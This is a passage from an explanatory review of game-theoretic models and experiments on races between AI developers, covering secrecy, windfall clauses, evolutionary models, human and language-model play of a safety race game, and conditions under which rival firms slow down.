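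Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more information in those milder conditions and keep it secret otherwise, though they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They also argue that the case of total ignorance was close to reality in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It fits today's companies less well, since each can use the products its rivals release. But as Fudenberg and Koh point out, companies often keep what they have built secret until they release it, so the current situation lies somewhere between private and public knowledge.

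### Luck and secrecy

In this model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two countries. A country whose score is ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and 95 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent, which matches the original model.

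Luck usually makes the race safer, because lowering safety then brings little advantage. It also limits the result that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. With an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, that holds only if m is above about 6, where a lead of 0.3 wins 86 per cent of the time. Below that, public knowledge makes the race safer, because countries that find they are far apart compete less and those that find they are close have less to gain from lowering safety. The advice to keep capabilities secret thus depends on small leads being nearly decisive, which Emery-Xu and colleagues expect mainly in the last stages of a race or in a mature field.

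They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but the Soviet Union kept its real numbers secret. The US Air Force privately believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They use the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, as an example of the opposite danger, a public demonstration that started a close race.

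The missile build-up supports the model only up to 1961. A country that discovers it has ten times as many missiles as its rival should ease off, yet the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. A missile build-up also has no finish line, so it is a poor match for a model in which the race ends when one side wins. The early history of the atomic bomb fits better. Physicists in several countries published their results on fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb still ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Their work became secret and hurried once a bomb looked feasible.

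Two further changes to the model make its predictions more pessimistic. In the first, the loser's system can also do damage, so overall safety is a weighted average of both countries' levels. Each country then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. With equal weights and an enmity of 1, two countries that don't know their capabilities may choose only half as much safety as before. In the second, some governments mind a disaster less than others, and the more cautious government responds to a careless rival by lowering its own standards. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to be the careless ones, because there is evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. That is a guess about AI, but in the model the cautious government lowers its standards whichever type of state is careless.

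A large gap between rivals does not always reduce the risk either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile laggard waits to deploy unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high.

### Sharing the winnings in advance

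Enmity looks like the easiest quantity in the model to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims to reduce it. O'Keefe and colleagues made a more specific proposal in 2020, the windfall clause, under which companies promise in advance to give a good part of any extremely large profits they make from AI to worthy causes. It was meant to spread the benefits of AI, but it also makes losing less bad, because the winner's money will support some causes the loser cares about.

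*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) works out how pledging to donate part of the prize affects safety. Let τ be the share of the prize that companies pledge, and let d be how much worse they rate a donation than keeping the money, on the same scale as enmity, e. The race then proceeds as if enmity had fallen from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the earlier example, the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. If both companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28. This is less than the lead, so the leader can choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster falls from 40 per cent to zero. The leader gives away half its prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The second company's rises from 0.3 to 0.65, so both would sign.

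Companies that sign before anyone knows who is ahead have to pledge more. The lead may turn out to be tiny, so only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees complete safety. With two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 2, pledging the whole prize is still worthwhile if d is below about 0.4. With five companies, the limit rises to about 0.67. They would then accept the clause even if they liked the causes less than a rival's win, because the race without it is so dangerous. Throughout, Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from the clause when the race is at its worst.

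The arithmetic is encouraging, but it holds only if the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company that has just built the most powerful technology in history may be able to ignore the courts. They also need every competitor to sign, and suggest a contract that takes effect only once all have done so, which means that one refusal would prevent the clause from applying to anyone. The scheme also works only if the winner can divide the prize. Profits can plausibly be divided, but a government that fears domination by a foreign power will fear losing almost as much even if the winner donates to charity.

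### More firms, less safety

Teams in the Armstrong model get their capability by luck and cannot buy more of it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

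This result applies when a fixed pool of resources is divided, as when a regulator breaks up a large company. A new entrant that brings its own money also enlarges the pool, which may affect safety differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then pay for precautions as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry.

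When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose a firm gains 10 by winning, every firm loses 20 in a disaster, and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. Even a firm certain to win would expect 6 − 8 = −2, so it would rather that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the firm can expect −8 if it stays out and 3 − 8 = −5 if it joins with an even chance of winning. It would join even if its entry raised the risk of disaster, as long as the risk stayed below 52 per cent. Dziuda explains that firms will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on development, although they would do the same if they wanted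 to look responsible.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar set of conditions the "suicide region" and finds that this region grows as the risk rises. As in the RAND model, a higher risk does little to discourage a player if a rival will create nearly the same danger anyway.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early or too late. A first-mover advantage can make them rush, especially when their technologies are alike. But they may also wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the others' experiments without running its own. Which effect is stronger depends on how much being first is worth compared with what a firm can learn by watching.

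### One choice and no replies

In the Armstrong model, as in a payoff table, all the teams choose once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues justify the equilibrium by describing teams that gradually lower their standards in response to one another. But teams that can respond to one another's cuts can also respond to one another's restraint, and the model leaves that out. It also cannot describe companies that repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work, or a promise that one team makes before the others choose.

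Suppose the leader in the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 could commit to complete safety before its rival chose. The rival would then win with a safety level just under 0.7, and the risk of disaster would fall from 40 to about 30 per cent. But the leader's payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.35, so it has no reason to make this commitment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment, and every firm can end up better off. A firm that slows down still has some chance of winning, whereas in the Armstrong model it loses for certain as soon as its score falls below its rival's.

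The model also simplifies by assuming that safety precautions only slow development. Some also improve the product, because customers have little use for a system that ignores instructions or leaks their data. A company would take those precautions even when tied with a rival. The model applies to precautions that delay a release and bring no commercial benefit, and nobody has measured what share of safety work they make up.

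The teams also have to build, and time matters only in deciding who is first. A developer may hurry for reasons other than the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the contest as one part of the incentive to hurry, alongside impatience and the hazard externality.

The finding that information is dangerous also depends on each team choosing only once. The teams learn about one another's capabilities, but they cannot watch what the others do and then respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can. Each firm knows that its rival will notice if it stops and may then stop too, so better information can help both of them hold back.

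## Repeated races: an evolutionary model and experiments with people and AI models

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds, so a developer can respond when it sees a rival cutting corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions only once.

### The rules of the race

Two developers race for a final prize B, which is W steps away, and in each round each developer chooses to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves a developer forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward s steps (s > 1), but risks a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Each round also yields a benefit b from products sold along the way, which the two developers share in proportion to their speed. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that works unsafely in every round, and proportionally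 lower for one that does so in only some rounds.

The table gives a developer's payoff for one round. The numbers in brackets are for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the values Han and colleagues use in most of their examples.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | b/2 − c (1) | b/(s + 1) − c (0.6) |
| **Play unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) (2.4) | b/2 (2) |

Within a single round, a player gets a higher payoff by playing unsafe, whatever the rival does. Two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones, because precautions lower a player's payoff, so the round on its own is a deadlock. Any reason for caution must come from the setback, which depends on the whole race.

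Suppose the race takes 100 steps, the prize is 10,000, and neither developer ever changes its behaviour. Their average payoffs per round are then:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | 152.4 × (1 − p) | 77 × (1 − p) |

Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize, which gives each 50 a round on top of the 1 from products. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish in 67 rounds, so each gets 75 a round from it. A safe developer facing an unsafe one never gets the prize.

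### Copying what succeeds

Most of the models so far assume that players work out their best reply, whereas evolutionary game theory assumes only that they tend to copy more successful players. Han and colleagues imagine a population of 100 developers who race one another in pairs. Sometimes a developer compares its average payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly developers respond to that difference. If β is 0.1, a developer copies someone who earns 10 more with a probability of 73 per cent, and someone who earns 10 less with a probability of 27 per cent. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then work out which strategy the population follows most of the time.

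In a large population, the strategy that earns more when half the developers follow each one tends to take over. With that split, an always-safe developer would average (51 + 0.6)/2 and an always-unsafe one (152.4 + 77)(1 − p)/2. Safe play therefore spreads only if p is above about 78 per cent, although two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above about a third. If the prize is much larger than the benefit from each round, these two thresholds are 1 − 1/(3s) and 1 − 1/s. They divide the range of risks into three zones, shown for s = 1.5.

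| Risk from always playing unsafe | Better for the developers jointly | What spreads | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Unsafe play | Innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe play | Unsafe play | Dilemma |
| Above 78% | Safe play | Safe play | Compliance |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone it changes nothing, and in the innovation zone it slows work that would benefit the developers collectively. For developers that never change their behaviour, the innovation zone is a deadlock. The dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67 per cent and a stag hunt above that. Adding developers to each race enlarges the dilemma zone until the compliance zone disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and takes the prize.

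Tit for Tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, does not help here. A developer that follows it falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize even if it then punishes the rival by playing unsafe too.

The innovation zone needs to be read with care because of how the model measures welfare. "Social welfare" here is the developers' average payoff, so harm to anyone else does not count. Han and colleagues check that their early-race results hold when a setback also hits the other racers, but they still leave out harm to the public. The zone also depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes a prize worth 50 per cent more if it arrives in two thirds of the time. Over the whole race, two safe developers earn 5,100 each and two unsafe ones earn 5,133 × (1 − p) each, so the pair does better with safety at any risk p above 1 per cent.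 Measuring per round makes more sense for companies that go straight on to the next product than for a race whose prize can be won only once.

### When the prize is far away

If the prize is a million steps away instead of a hundred, it hardly matters, and developers compete for the benefit in each round. Monitoring then becomes important. Suppose an unsafe developer has a 60 per cent chance of being found out in any round, in which case it earns nothing and its rival takes the whole market, unless the rival is also unsafe and found out. The payoffs per round are now:

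| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | 1 | 2.04 |
| **Play unsafe** | 0.96 × (1 − p) | 1.28 × (1 − p) |

Safe play is now dominant, but both developers would earn more by being unsafe if p is below about 22 per cent. When the risk is very low, this is a prisoner's dilemma with the roles reversed, in which taking precautions is the selfish move because it wins customers from a rival that gets caught. Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring then, and even encouragement to take risks. Their advice follows from their payoffs, but these again leave out the customers who would use the unsafe products.

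Whether regulation helps thus depends on how large the risk is and how far off the prize is, and people who disagree about regulating AI disagree about both. The assumption that developers copy one another also fits some races better than others. Companies that launch products every few months can see which approach succeeds. If only a handful of developers are racing for superintelligence, and the race happens once, they may have nobody to learn from until it is over.

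### Networks, punishments and rewards

In the original model, any developer can race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers in a network where each races and copies only its neighbours. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely change. In a network with a few highly connected developers, or hubs, unsafe play becomes much less common in the dilemma zone, though it doesn't disappear. Hubs tend to play safe in short races and can lead others to do the same, so making a few of them permanently safe shifts much of the population towards safety.

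This would help a regulator that can reach only the largest companies. But the result depends on adding up a developer's payoffs from all its races, which gives hubs high totals and therefore many imitators. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each total by the number of races, the benefit of the network mostly disappears. In long races, a single permanently safe hub among a thousand developers is usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the developers would jointly gain from taking risks.

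In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race in which safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one, but lose some of their own speed by doing so. They suggest that a company could punish by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and reward by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishment works even when it greatly slows the punisher. If a safe developer can stop an unsafe rival by also stopping itself, the safe strategy prevails throughout the dilemma zone. The logic is similar to that of the sabotage between states that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

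In the innovation zone, effective punishment suppresses risk-taking that would benefit the developers, while rewards do not. But rewards usually reduce unsafe play less than punishment does in the dilemma zone, and developers who give them remain rare because safe developers who accept rewards without giving any do better. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while the risk is unknown and sanctions once it is clearly high. Their model does not include the risk of waiting for clear evidence about a technology whose worst outcome would be irreversible.

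### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them to play companies racing for "technological supremacy". About 44 per cent of the participants were from South Africa.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. The round payoffs were the same as in the original model. Each player got 1 if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6. Safe play moved a player forward one step, and unsafe play one and a half. After every round, the players saw each other's choice and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending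 after the fifth and each later round, which gives nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

The winner then risked a setback that would take away all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair. The loser kept its round payoffs and faced no setback.

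Two players who are always safe expect half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 point, or 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 50 + 18 = 68, multiplied by 1 minus the maximum risk. Safety is therefore jointly better once the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent. In the original model the threshold was a third, because unsafe developers also got the prize sooner. In the experiment, speed only decides who wins. For players who never change their behaviour, the expected payoffs are:

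| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

Players who can switch between safe and unsafe choices face a stronger temptation to be unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player who is unsafe just once against an always-safe rival wins by half a step and has less than a 7 per cent chance of a setback. This strategy is worth about 103 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, it is worth about 99.

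From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. They added the 10 per cent group later. Its higher rate of unsafe play is only weak evidence that risk matters, because 69 per cent of that group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two, and the difference in play is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The gamble that participants chose beforehand, as a measure of their appetite for risk, did not predict who would play unsafe.

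The rival's last move was a better predictor of a participant's next one. If the players were about level and the participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, so a 50 per cent chance would rise to 65 per cent. After a round in which both had played safe, each step ahead reduced a participant's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. A participant with a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe when level would have a 57 per cent chance when one step behind.

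The effect of falling behind is less solid than the experiment's title suggests. It applies after a participant's own safe move. After an unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, and players who are ahead are slightly more likely to stay unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, and neither quite reaches statistical significance in the type of analysis they had planned in advance. They also warn against interpreting the figures as causal. A player who prefers unsafe moves whatever the rival does may provoke the rival into unsafe moves and then carry on, which would look like a response to the rival.

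Still, experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma have often found that people copy each other's moves, so they probably do so here too. The evolutionary model does less well. If players strongly tend to copy success, it predicts unsafe play in about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of rounds at the three levels of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han could come close to the actual behaviour only by assuming that payoffs barely affect whom players copy and that players often choose a strategy at random.

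### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Most were small, cheap versions, though Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were among them. In the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The human average was 56 per cent.

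Pham and colleagues then used a program to group similar sequences of moves, without specifying the patterns in advance. The program found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. By contrast, 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two patterns that begin with both players choosing the safe move. At each level of risk, human players ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while most models stayed within a narrow range.

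This is partly to be expected, because the human sample contains 340 different people, whereas each model's sample is one system answering the same instructions many times. A fairer test of diversity would compare a model with one person who plays repeatedly, or compare all the models together with all the people. Still, the comparison shows that a single model is a poor substitute for a population, which matters to researchers who want to simulate races cheaply.

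A model can also match the human average for different reasons. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe play is almost the same as people's. But when Pham and colleagues predicted each choice from the state of the game, the rival's last move accounted for 7 per cent of the predictive weight for that model and 48 per cent for people. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51 per cent, although it played unsafely far less often. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players.

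Risk also affected the models differently. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Those are the better choices for two identical players who never vary their play. At a risk of 10 per cent, being unsafe together yields a payoff of 61.2, compared with 59 for being safe together, but at 90 per cent it yields only 6.8. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk. In races with three to five players, the two GPT models' unsafe play did not steadily rise or fall as the number of players grew.

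These rates are poor measures of how safe a model is. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

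Results from other games are just as varied. Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. In 39 per cent of cases, the models failed to make the choice that was best for both sides combined. The share of cooperative choices in prisoner's dilemmas ranged from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. In one version of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several open models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for people.

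### From players to firms

The experiment records what people do when speed earns them money, which a survey about slowing AI down cannot do. Because every participant had a rival, the results do not show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Some participants might have taken the same risks alone for the higher round payoffs. A version in which one developer works towards a fixed prize without a competitor would help to separate the two motives.

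The setback also differs from an AI disaster in that it can hit only the winner. When the risk is high, a player therefore does best by finishing just behind. Suppose one player is always unsafe and the other starts safe and then copies it. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the copier finishes a nine-round race half a step behind with 16.6 points, while the winner's expected score is only 11.8. Coming second would not protect a developer from a loss of control over superintelligence, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality that makes AI races most worrying.

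Firms also know less about their rivals than the participants did, who saw every move their rival made. A company must guess how much testing its competitors did. If firms respond to each other as the participants did, mistaken guesses could lead both sides to make repeated unsafe choices that neither intended. Reliable information about a rival's precautions could prevent this if the rival was in fact being careful.

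Choosing within two minutes for a £2 prize is also very different from making a decision that passes through engineers, lawyers and a board. Those people may be more careful, or they may respond more strongly to a rival because their jobs are at stake. Company records could help settle this. If the pattern carries over, the records should show that firms shorten their safety testing after a competitor visibly shortens its own, and that firms that have fallen behind do so more than leaders.

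The rules determine much of the outcome, because they make unsafe work always faster and always more profitable in the short run. The participants also could not make agreements, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what rivals would do if they could. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, describes conditions under which AI development need not become a race, such as shared safety tests, joint attempts to find weaknesses in systems, and schemes to divide extraordinary profits.

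## Whether rivals can slow down without an outside rule

Companies that compete for years can watch each other and adjust their speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that this could lead two profit-seeking firms to slow down without a government or contract forcing them to, if the danger is large enough and each firm expects the other to slow down too.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1, so firms that move at g make progress without danger. If the more capable firm goes beyond the threshold, both firms face the hazard.

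A firm's yearly profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Racing makes a firm's own profit grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then match its speed. If they are already slightly above it, they pause until the threshold catches up. If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. Under this strategy the leader may give up its lead, and the follower loses nothing by catching up, whereas some critics of a government-imposed slowdown fear that it would mainly protect the leading firms.

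### Three levels of danger

Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, so profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race. Safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5), and firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. The hazard is a constant h whenever the frontier is above the threshold.

Two firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at 5 per cent, and each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10, times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, their profits grow at 10 per cent, but the hazard, h, acts like an addition to the discount rate, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 + h − 0.10), or 1/(0.05 + h), times its current yearly profit.

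| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 7% | 50% | 8.3 | 10 | Both |
| 12% | 70% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing only |

Once the hazard reaches 5 per cent, pacing is worth at least as much to both firms as racing. Below that, they cannot pace forever in equilibrium, because either firm can get at least the value of racing by going at full speed.

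The racing strategy stops being an equilibrium when the hazard reaches 10 per cent. A firm that slows down alone, from full speed to the speed of the threshold, gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm also escapes half the harm from the rival's progress, so it gives up only 5 points. When the hazard is between 5 and 10 per cent, the firms therefore gain by slowing down together, but neither gains by slowing down alone. Above 10 per cent, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper cutoff is (1 − g)α.

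The lower cutoff is based only on the firms' profits. At a hazard of 3 per cent, both firms choose a one in four chance of disaster within a decade. Anyone who bears the risk without sharing the profits would want them to slow down much sooner.

Firms can also wait too long to pause. At a hazard of 7 per cent, two evenly matched firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 20 months. At 12 per cent, they will pause for up to nearly four years. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they keep racing, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed for too long.

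Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advances at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 4 per cent, and firms facing a hazard of 3 per cent can sustain pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, because the race then takes a long time to become very dangerous.

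### Expectations in the middle region

At a hazard of 7 per cent, both firms prefer that both pace, but neither can make that happen alone. Suppose a leader is on the threshold and its rival needs a year to catch up if the leader paces. If the leader races, it is worth 8.3 times its current profit. If it paces for that year and the rival then paces too, it is worth 9.5 times. If the rival catches up and keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead in exchange for one safe year and is worth 8.1 times. The leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do, and the rival faces the same problem.

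With these numbers, the leader should risk slowing down if it thinks the rival is more than 16 per cent likely to slow down too. This low threshold is encouraging, but it assumes that the leader can see at once if the rival has not slowed down, and can then start racing again.

The threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces until either one races, after which both race forever. The threat is credible in the middle region because racing is an equilibrium there. A firm that expects its rival to race wants to race too, which helps enforce restraint but also makes it fragile.

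Fiercer competition widens the middle region. If α is 0.50 and β is 0.40, joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same as before, but a firm that slows down alone gives up much more. The upper cutoff rises from 10 to 25 per cent, so firms can remain stuck in a race at hazards where a leader would previously have slowed down by itself.

Cooperation between firms does not guarantee safety either. Fudenberg and Koh show that sufficiently patient firms can sometimes do better than pacing by taking turns going beyond the threshold. Each firm accepts some danger from the other's turn in return for a turn of its own.

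### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. In this version, rivals see only deployed models, and only deployed models bring profit and danger. A firm can therefore pretend to slow down while it keeps racing in secret, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lead that the rival cannot close.

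At hazards between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the two versions of the example, the longest lag is:

| | Hazard of 5.2% | Hazard of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| **Milder competition (α = 0.20, β = 0.10)** | 5 months | 4 years 8 months |
| **Fiercer competition (α = 0.50, β = 0.40)** | 5 weeks | 11 to 12 months |

Secrecy therefore matters most when firms compete fiercely and only just prefer pacing. They can sustain pacing above the upper cutoff however long the lag, and openness does not help below the lower one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an independent evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

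In their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that only further development creates danger. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, competition can push them no further than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped. A firm that reaches that point can safely stop, because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

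The paper then gives each firm some doubt about its rival, which may be of a type that never stops. In one example racing has a hazard of 1 a year, which means that disaster comes after a year on average, and a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9 per cent, both firms race until disaster strikes.
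- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, stopping together and never stopping are both equilibria.
- Above about 17 per cent, two rational firms might still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 per cent trust, the chance is at most about 4 per cent.

Better monitoring can make it harder for firms to stop when trust is low. If firms notice a stop quickly, each loses little by racing until it sees the other stop, and if both wait, neither stops. At a trust of about 8 per cent, firms can stop together if they take more than about 28 months to notice, but not if they take between 7 and 28 months. If they take less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow. These figures are for an extremely dangerous technology and very distrustful firms, so they are not an argument against openness in general. But they show that a firm needs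 a reason to stop first as well as a way to check on its rival.

### The "suicide region"

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025. In his model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. Deployment costs *I* and succeeds with probability *π*, in which case the winner gets a prize *V* and the loser gets nothing. If deployment fails, both lose *D*. Waiting gives safety research more time and so raises *π*.

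Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 200 and V is 40. The player that deploys expects 32 − 40 − 10 = −18. The other expects −40, because it bears the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Deploying is therefore better than letting the rival deploy, although both players would be better off if neither did. If the other figures stay the same, deploying is better than letting the rival deploy when the prize, V, exceeds 12.5, but its expected value is positive only when V exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

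A larger D widens this region. The expected loss from disaster is the same for the player that deploys and the one that does not, so it cancels out when a player compares the two. Doubling D to 400 leaves the first threshold at 12.5 and raises the second to 112.5. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because a state that holds back can hope to avoid the war.

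Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. In this example, a player that puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75 will deploy even if the prize is almost worthless. In that case, a small disaster that made everyone more afraid would speed up the race.

This result depends on comparing deployment with letting the rival deploy. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, so waiting removes none of the danger. Suppose instead that either player can hold back, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of being first and the loser spends nothing. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

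| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −40, −18 |
| **A deploys** | −18, −40 | −29, −29 |

This is a stag hunt. If B deploys, A gains 11 by deploying too, whatever the size of the disaster. If B waits, A loses 18 by deploying. A should therefore wait if it is more than 38 per cent sure that B will wait. If D is 400, A would lose 58 by deploying alone, and the threshold falls to 16 per cent. A greater disaster therefore does discourage racing when restraint is a possible outcome.

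The two results differ because one player's restraint can lead to the other's in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's. In Tan's model, deployment happens once and can't be reversed, and a player that waits can neither reward a patient rival nor punish a hasty one. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the race never ends, and each firm can respond to what the other does. Their model seems a better fit for companies that release one AI model after another. But if a single system could give its owner a decisive advantage, the last stretch of the race would look more like Tan's model.

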